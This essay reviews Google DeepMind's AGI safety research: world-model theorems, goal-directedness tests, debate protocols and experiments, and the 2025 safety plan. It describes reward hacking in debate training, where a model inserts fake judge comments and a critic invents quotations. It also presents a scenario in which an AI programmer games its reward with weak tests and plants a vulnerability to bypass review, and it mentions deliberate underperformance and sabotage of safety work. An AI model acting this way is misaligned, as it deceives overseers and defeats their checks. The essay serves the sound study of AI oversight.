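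An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are similarly likely to succeed. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat p$ is the estimate, Richens and his co-authors prove that

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 when $n$ is 11 and 0.07 when $n$ is 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on goals of length 101 still reveals the probability to within about 0.2. Longer goals are more informative because the agent has to distinguish between more similar probabilities.

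A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is, and nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The theorem doesn't show that an agent trained with MONA lacks a world model, because it concerns the goals an agent can achieve, whereas MONA limits which rewards train each action. Non-myopic approval can still teach an agent to complete long tasks.

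An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to achieve new goals in a familiar one. If a robot vacuum cleaner's brush jams and its warning light comes on in the same step, the robot can plan well by predicting that the two occur together. Which one causes the other matters only after someone disconnects the light.

### Whether trained networks have such models

Richens and his co-authors prove that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy determines one, and they say explicitly that the agent need not use that model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, although nothing in it makes predictions. It is plausible that no developer could train such a table for a complicated environment, and that a network that handles many goals has therefore probably learned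 something more compact. But this is a claim about how networks learn and does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem improves on older arguments of this type. Classical results in decision theory show that a sufficiently consistent agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. In this theorem, the recovered model has to match the real environment, because an agent with a badly wrong model would fail at some of the goals.

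Another objection is that no real agent meets the theorem's assumption of competence at every goal up to a given length. The proof needs only a small set of these goals, and the researchers also tested agents that violate the assumption, training them in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length $n$.

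This is good evidence that the method tolerates some incompetence, but only in an environment with 2,000 possible transitions. Nobody can list all the states of a web browser or an office, and a language model working in either sees only a small part of it. *General agents contain world models* leaves partly observed environments as an open question, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

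Richens and his co-authors hope that overseers will be able to extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. They note that the model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when reward hacking becomes a greater concern. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, the error bound for $n=101$ and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, or five times the true probability. Overseers would probably care most about such accidents. The method also assumes that the agent does its best at the test goals, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that deliberately fails them.

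AI developers have taken a different lesson from the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate the environments that agents work in, cites it as proof that general agents need world models. The paper also argues that world modelling is a missing piece in research on language-model agents. The theorem supports the first claim under its assumptions. It gives less support to building a separate world model, because an already general agent would have learned one implicitly. Richens and his co-authors do favour explicit models, arguing that developers cannot avoid the difficulty of learning a world model and might as well get the benefits.

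### Testing language models with blocks

Both world-model theorems take the agent's goal as given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how far models use their abilities to pursue a goal that somebody gives them. Richens and Shah were among the co-authors. They argue that earlier measures, including the group's own, confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Their measure compares a model's average return $R_\pi$ with the return $R_{\pi_c^*}$ it would get by making full use of its capabilities $c$, and with the return $R_{\pi_0}$ from acting at random:

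$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18 cm. If its actual towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the measuring ability it has.

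To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated an agent that used all of them fully. They used four tasks in a text-based world of three to five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
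| Plan and execute | Plan two such towers and build them despite disruptions | The same three, and building |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All five |

The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The number of measurements was not limited. In the two-tower tasks, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

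The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers could not rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. The clearest failure was that every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm for three of them, which were too close to rank given the measurement error. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them and built a poor pair of towers.

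Models' goal-directedness did not always match their performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than other models in the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about a model, at least within the blocks environment.

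A low score could have other causes. Models may get worse as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Poor planning could also lower scores, but the transcripts nearly always showed the right general approach. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on information gathering when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

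Competing goals are harder to rule out. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal very effectively. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks goals of its own. A high score isn't always desirable, since, as they point out, many ethical principles forbid an agent from using every available means to its end.

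The scores also provide little evidence about current agents. The researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, and they wanted to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as an established property. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) continues this work with a different method. It first tests an agent's capabilities, then changes the environment in controlled ways and looks for information about the goal in the network's internal activations. The agent handled instrumental goals and changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A score based only on the agent's success rate might not have revealed this weakness.

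## Amplified oversight: debate in theory and in experiment

MONA limits the agent to plans that its overseer understands. Amplified oversight instead uses AI to improve the overseer's judgement. Shah and colleagues want it to work even if the system has a wide range of superhuman abilities. Most researchers call this scalable oversight, but the team avoids that name because it could also mean checking a large number of outputs.

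The team has worked mainly on debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable debaters argue for opposite answers, and the verdict of a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, sets the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first cites a library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library the program uses, without understanding the whole program.

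### What optimal debaters can prove

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate between optimal debaters lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although it may need exponentially many steps.

The debaters repeatedly halve the computation they disagree about. Suppose one debater claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes", and the other disagrees. The first debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain a mistake, so the second debater picks a half and they repeat the process on that half. After about 40 rounds, a single step is left, which the judge can check.

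To pick the right half every time, the honest debater must know what the memory should contain at each midpoint, which may mean running the whole computation. Shah and colleagues object that real AI systems are not optimal, so the debater that developers actually train may be unable to refute a lie that an optimal debater could.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. It is not, because it equals 89 × 97. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into ten groups, and says that each group contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true, and the honest debater has to challenge the one about the group that contains 89.

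Finding the prime factors of 8,633 is easy. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find them, although a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Both debaters then know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. An honest debater who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the right group, and the dishonest debater can then divide that group again. The chance of guessing right in all five of the first five rounds is one in 100,000.

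Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments. The 2018 theorem was still correct, since it assumed optimal debaters and an optimal debater could have factored the number, but the experiments showed that this assumption mattered in practice.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring a complete argument. The first debater writes out every step in enough detail for a person to check. The second debater points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find any mistake by going through the steps one at a time.

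If the argument takes $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. For a contract written by an AI model, raters would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

A second theorem allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a model reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaves out one study as flawed, and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree that it is flawed. If the critic objects, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can increase that probability.

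Here the number of ratings depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in human judgement, not on the length of the argument. Even if the conclusion is no more sensitive than the judgements themselves, the published protocol still needs about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step, because it checks the predicted split among raters against the actual split to within 1/600.

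The larger limitation is that a complete argument must exist and the honest debater must be able to write it. A model that wrote a program would have to document how every part works. Very capable systems may also reach correct conclusions for which no argument of manageable length would satisfy a person. Shah and colleagues wanted a protocol in which the honest debater's work depended on the length of an argument that an AI system could judge.

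### Estimating where the mistake might be

The 2025 protocol goes back to dividing a claim into smaller ones, but no longer requires the critic to find the mistake. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
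3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover gains or loses points depending on how far off the estimator's previous probability was and whether the prover correctly named the direction of the error. The error is measured against the estimator's new probability until the last round, when it is measured against the person's judgement.

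In the prime number example, the estimator can say that one of the ten claims is false without knowing which, and give each a 90% probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random, says that 90% is too low, and a judge settles it at once. The prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, so its average gain is zero. To do better, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

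Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all its subclaims correctly and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure.

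With $d$ levels of subclaims, the honest prover can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the expected payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can make smaller by doing more work. A prover that always gives wrong answers can therefore expect almost nothing. This second guarantee does not require stability. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but less useful.

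Debate can also require a lot of computation. Training takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before the difference in payoff becomes noticeable. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the drug studies but a million for the 100-step proof. The bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

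Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. In the same month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presented protocols in which a model proves its work to the judge without an opponent.

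### Weak models judging strong ones

While this theory was developing, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helped existing language models judge stronger ones. They took 128 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from each of nine tasks:

- three reading tasks, in which the debaters saw an article and the judge saw only the passages they quoted
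- five tasks in which the judge and debaters had the same information, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, school mathematics and advanced science
- one task with college-level questions about images, which everyone could see

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges were more accurate with debate on all the tasks. This is a low standard, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A more demanding comparison is with the same judge answering alone, without the article:

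| Judge | Debate on reading tasks | Debate with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

On the reading tasks, every judge did better with the article than with debate. Shah and colleagues had expected debate to be nearly as good, since an opponent can expose a misleading quotation. When everyone had the same information, debate had little or no benefit. This finding comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

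Debate also needs to produce more accurate judgements as the debaters improve. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the reading tasks, but made little difference on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn did not help substantially.

These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern debaters that have trained until neither can improve. These debaters had no such training, and they did not have to narrow their disagreement to one step the judge could check. Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were good and the judges were the problem. An analysis of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly partly supports this view. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly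 pointed out the flaw in the other's argument. The errors in the 12 about common misconceptions had more varied causes, and in half of those debates the question was ambiguous.

Another comparison is more encouraging for using debate in training. When the consultant could choose its answer, the judge was about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge noticed wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones less often. Debate did not raise overall accuracy, because most choices were already right: Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions where it and the judge had the same information, and on 88% of the reading questions. But training on the judge's verdicts would reinforce a consultant's mistakes more often than a debater's.

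### Helping people check facts

Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human judges. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

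They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, these shares of ratings were correct:

| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than without help |
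| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than without help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | no significant change | no significant change |

Only the search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Correct reasoning and verdicts helped raters, but incorrect ones led to overtrust. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overtrust, even without the reasoning. The debate avoided overtrust, but it was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and raters may have ignored it.

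In a further round, Jain and colleagues combined majority votes by raters who saw the evidence with the fact-checker's verdicts on the remaining claims, and reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the gain over 89.3%, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. Later, once raters had improved at the task, the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

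The benefit of combining human and AI judgements may also be specific to this task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining them added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of AI alone, and people were right and AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items.

People may still be better judges of debates than weak models are. Outside DeepMind, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not help them. Their starting accuracy was low because the study deliberately included many people who began with a false belief, but 57.6% is still not far above chance for a question with two answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved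 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Training models to debate

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the team's effort on amplified oversight was going into debate experiments it had not yet published. In August, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reported on debaters trained on a judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgement provides the reward.

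The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The judge had no access to the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

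Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, the model did not learn to do this, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key would value this stability because they could not tell when to stop training.

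Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The evidence for this smaller benefit comes from four runs with a critic and three without, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain it is.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, though letting the first player reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

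Another test supports the team's earlier suspicion that the judge is the weak point. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

The judge in these experiments had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A critic could find a real flaw in a solution whose answer was still right, so the judge might have to solve the problem independently. In the theoretical protocols, by contrast, a disagreement ends with one small claim that the judge can check. The experiments did not use the prover–estimator rules, so they provide no evidence about whether real arguments are stable enough for that protocol.

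The theorems treat the judge's verdict as the truth, apart from random variation, but the trained models won by exploiting mistakes that the judge made repeatedly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed systematic human errors as a problem for future protocols.

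## The 2025 plan: why it prefers methods that are ready soon

The theorems about debate describe debaters that play perfectly, while the experiments test imperfect models that already exist. In April 2025, the team explained which kind of research it wanted to rely on in general. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues write that some safety methods could provide "more robust, general theoretical guarantees" but may not be ready in time. Others are "ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner, but with rough edges". They build their plan mainly from these rougher methods, and their argument for doing so has six steps:

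1. Some harms from AI would be so severe that developers must prevent them before anyone has seen them happen.
2. Evidence about such harms is scarce, so early precautions may turn out to be the wrong ones.
3. Developers will go on building AI in much the same way as now.
4. Very capable systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.
5. General capabilities will not jump sharply as long as compute, data and research effort grow gradually.
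6. Developers should therefore prepare measures that they can quickly add to present training methods, test them on each new generation of models, and put off work on risks that they cannot yet foresee.

Shah and colleagues call this an "anytime" approach. They define very capable systems as ones that at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume that AI will not stop improving at human level and that AI research may speed itself up. People will then need AI help to judge AI systems, and AI will have to do much of the safety research.

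### Acting before the evidence arrives

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. This approach fails when a single incident could significantly harm humanity. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they ruled it out by calculation.

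The example supports acting in advance, but it fits poorly with a plan that relies on experiments. The physicists wanted a theoretical answer and got one because they already understood nuclear reactions well. Shah and colleagues say they would ideally have guarantees for AI too, but they think the science of deep learning cannot yet provide them, and that it is unclear whether any mathematical theory could cover a system operating in the open-ended real world. The choice between experiments and theory therefore depends on which can deliver in time, since the severity of a harm does not by itself favour experiments.

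Acting in advance leads to an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report*, because a measure developed for a future problem may prove unworkable, excessive or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues respond by working now on risks that could follow from foreseeable improvements, including risks from systems with concepts that people do not easily understand. They defer work on superintelligence, models that edit their own weights, and goal drift, in which a model learns so much while it is in use that its goals change.

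They deferred goal drift because they judged that the models of early 2025 were still poor at learning new skills while in use. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his long review of the paper, *On Google's Safety Plan*, suspects they were already wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* later gave his suspicion some indirect support, because three models kept using an exploit they had found while playing, without further training. This doesn't show that their goals changed, though, since they may have been pursuing a high score throughout.

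### The present paradigm and the 2030 date

Shah and colleagues describe the present paradigm as learning and search, driven by more compute, more data and better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, faster than mobile phone use or genome sequencing grew at their peaks. According to another analysis they cite, a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030.

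The plan would cope better with stalled progress than with a change of paradigm. If progress stalls, much of the research will lose its relevance, but severe risks will also be less likely. Shah and colleagues say that they will have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a different paradigm takes over. The premise has held up so far, since the models that researchers tested for reward hacking and debate in 2025 and 2026 were all language models from the same paradigm.

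Shah and colleagues claim only that a 2030 timeline is plausible. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Shah and colleagues also cite a review of earlier predictions, which found that experts contradicted each other and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. This is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

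It is less clear how much a merely plausible date should affect the choice of methods. Suppose that an empirical method available now would halve the risk, while a theory would remove 90% of it if researchers finished in time. A developer who could fund only one should choose the empirical method if the chance of the theory arriving too late is above 44%. These numbers are invented, but the best division of effort does depend on how likely short timelines are and how long the theory would take. The case for having *some* anytime measures is much stronger, because without them a developer would have nothing ready if powerful systems came early.

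Shah and colleagues call anytime methods an appropriate focus for a frontier developer's main approach. They add that longer-term research also deserves investment because it could provide more safety. Their examples are agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods such as software verification.

### What approximate continuity requires

The team's ability to learn by testing depends on approximate continuity, the premise that general capabilities grow smoothly with compute, data and research effort. If this holds, developers can find a flawed assumption in one generation of models and correct it before the next, so their measures only have to work for the next few generations. Shah and colleagues allow for sudden improvements that are rare, limited to a narrow skill, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

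They support the premise partly with the history of other technologies. A search of that history found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but suggested that such jumps are rare. They also cite a study that predicted AI models' overall scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That accuracy would rule out the most extreme surprises, but a developer who expected a score of 50% on a dangerous task might still get 30% or 70%.

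Performance on single tasks is less predictable, although some apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12% and then to 82%. Researchers who measured the steps would see steady progress. Shah and colleagues concede that this is not entirely reassuring, because the whole task is often what matters in practice, and researchers may identify the smoother measure only in hindsight.

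Zvi accepts most of the assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps from the outside, and Zvi expects more. In the comments, someone from the paper's team replied that those jumps were well within the team's definition, and that the approach was meant to handle larger ones. A new release can look like a jump to users even if its developers saw gradual progress. The commenter also admitted that the team could be wrong.

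This answers the point about past models, but Zvi also objects that gradual improvements in capability can change behaviour abruptly once a new strategy becomes workable. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, though they expect the impact to be small because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in jumps. But that argument concerns the average course of progress, whereas a safety team has to worry about particular strategies. In the 20-step example, a developer can forecast the jump only by knowing which steps to measure, and nobody can know that for a strategy they haven't thought of.

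Zvi asks the team to decide in advance who may stop an experiment, who must stop it, and what happens next, since there will be strong pressure to carry on. He does not ask the team to plan in equal detail for a sudden jump. The request seems reasonable even for someone who thinks progress will probably be continuous, because such a procedure takes little work compared with the rest of the plan.

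### Gradual in inputs, fast in months

The continuity premise concerns inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and capabilities could grow just as quickly without breaking the premise. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a model from growth economics:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $I$ is research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant. The higher $\beta$ is, the harder improvements become to find as software gets better, and the higher $\lambda$ is, the more extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers $c$, then $I=cA$, and the growth rate becomes $\theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress therefore speeds up if $\lambda > \beta$ and slows down if $\lambda < \beta$.

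If $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes eight months, roughly the historical pace for language models, ten doublings take 46 months instead of 80, and the tenth takes just over two months. A three-month safety experiment would then take longer than a doubling.

Nobody knows whether the actual values are like this. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also predicts progress that is too fast because it leaves out the compute that experiments need, and too slow because it leaves out growth in the number of computers.

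Their answer to rapid progress is to have AI speed up safety research as well. They expect AI to help with tasks common to safety and capabilities research, such as running experiments, so both should accelerate at similar rates at first. After that, they find it hard to predict which will gain more. A misaligned model could also sabotage the safety work. Monitoring may prevent such a model from causing a disaster, but it cannot make the model try its best to align its successor, so developers need a model that is already aligned for that task.

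Commenters on *Google DeepMind*, the team's forum post about the plan, disagreed about how far this could go. One expected each model to be at most as well aligned as the model that helped to train it. Someone replying for the team thought alignment could either improve or worsen between models, since a more capable model can find more of the situations in which its successor would misbehave, and developers can then train on them. Neither had evidence from several generations of models, so this part of the plan is still a hypothesis. If progress does accelerate, there will be little time to test it.

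### Whether tests on weaker models carry over

Even if progress is gradual and slow, the results of tests on today's models may not apply to much stronger ones. The same reader of the forum post could not imagine any result on current systems that would show debate working all the way to AGI. The reader also suspected that debate assumes honest debaters. The team's side answered this suspicion by citing theorems in which honesty is a winning move. These theorems assume that the models are capable enough, but not that they already have the goal of being honest. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning may not find the behaviour that the theorems describe. So although the plan favours experiments, its defenders also relied on theorems to explain why a method tested on weak models might work on strong ones.

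Shah defended the premise in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. According to host Robert Wiblin's summary, Shah expects to see problems coming and thinks researchers can already make progress by trial and error on challenges such as overseeing superhuman systems. Shah concedes some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. In the transcript posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not try to forecast every problem that AI development will bring.

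Shah's exception matters because a model that could not possibly take over has nothing to gain by trying, so its good behaviour reveals little about a model that could. Shah and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which one team looks for situations that break a safety method, sometimes by deliberately building a model with a hidden flaw. In one such test, several teams found a model's hidden objective, but the only team without access to the training data failed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving there are none.

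Events so far have supported the premise more than its critics might have expected. Debate experiments exposed obfuscated arguments in 2020 and the exploitation of judges in 2026, long before anyone relied on debate to control a dangerous system. Reward hacking also became common while people could still catch it. But these are all failures that people detected, and the greatest threat to the premise is failures that appear only once models can hide them.

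Zvi suggests testing amplified oversight with less skilled people instead of waiting for stronger AI. Researchers could ask people who have never learned to program to judge code with AI help, and measure how well they do. Kenton and colleagues had already tried something similar with weak models as judges. A test with people would be more informative about human oversight, and developers can run it now.

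### Whether the company would act on it

An anytime measure helps only if managers use it. Another reader of the forum post was happy with the plan but thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept measures that required moderate sacrifices. Shah and colleagues call for careful cost-benefit analysis wherever a safety measure would limit the benefits of AGI.

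A commenter on Zvi's review called the continuity assumption "rather convenient", since company safety plans never seem to recommend anything at odds with racing ahead. The motive behind an assumption doesn't make it false, and another commenter thought this one quite likely to hold but would not rely on it in a safety case. That distinction is sensible, because an assumption can be good enough for choosing research projects but too uncertain for deciding whether to release a system.

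In *Import AI 407*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the competitor Anthropic, also praised Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. He was puzzled that such worrying statements from AI developers did not attract more attention.

### Misalignment and its two sources

The plan still contains much conceptual work. Shah and colleagues define misaligned behaviour as harmful output that a system produces for *intrinsic* reasons its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put the reason into words. If a chatbot tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the joke is a mistake and not misalignment.

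The 2025 plan traces misalignment to specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, the two failures that the team had classified in earlier work. In one scenario that combines both, developers reward an AI programmer whenever they deploy one of its code changes. It games this reward by writing tests too weak to catch faults. Its training was consistent with two goals, writing good code and getting its changes deployed, and it learned the second. When the developers give it more permissions, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

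This is a case of deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns Shah and colleagues most. The system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Shah and colleagues consider specification gaming very common, and think models are very likely to learn to plan while in use. They are least sure whether goal misgeneralisation will produce harmful long-term goals, and rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. This is also the factor the theory covers least.

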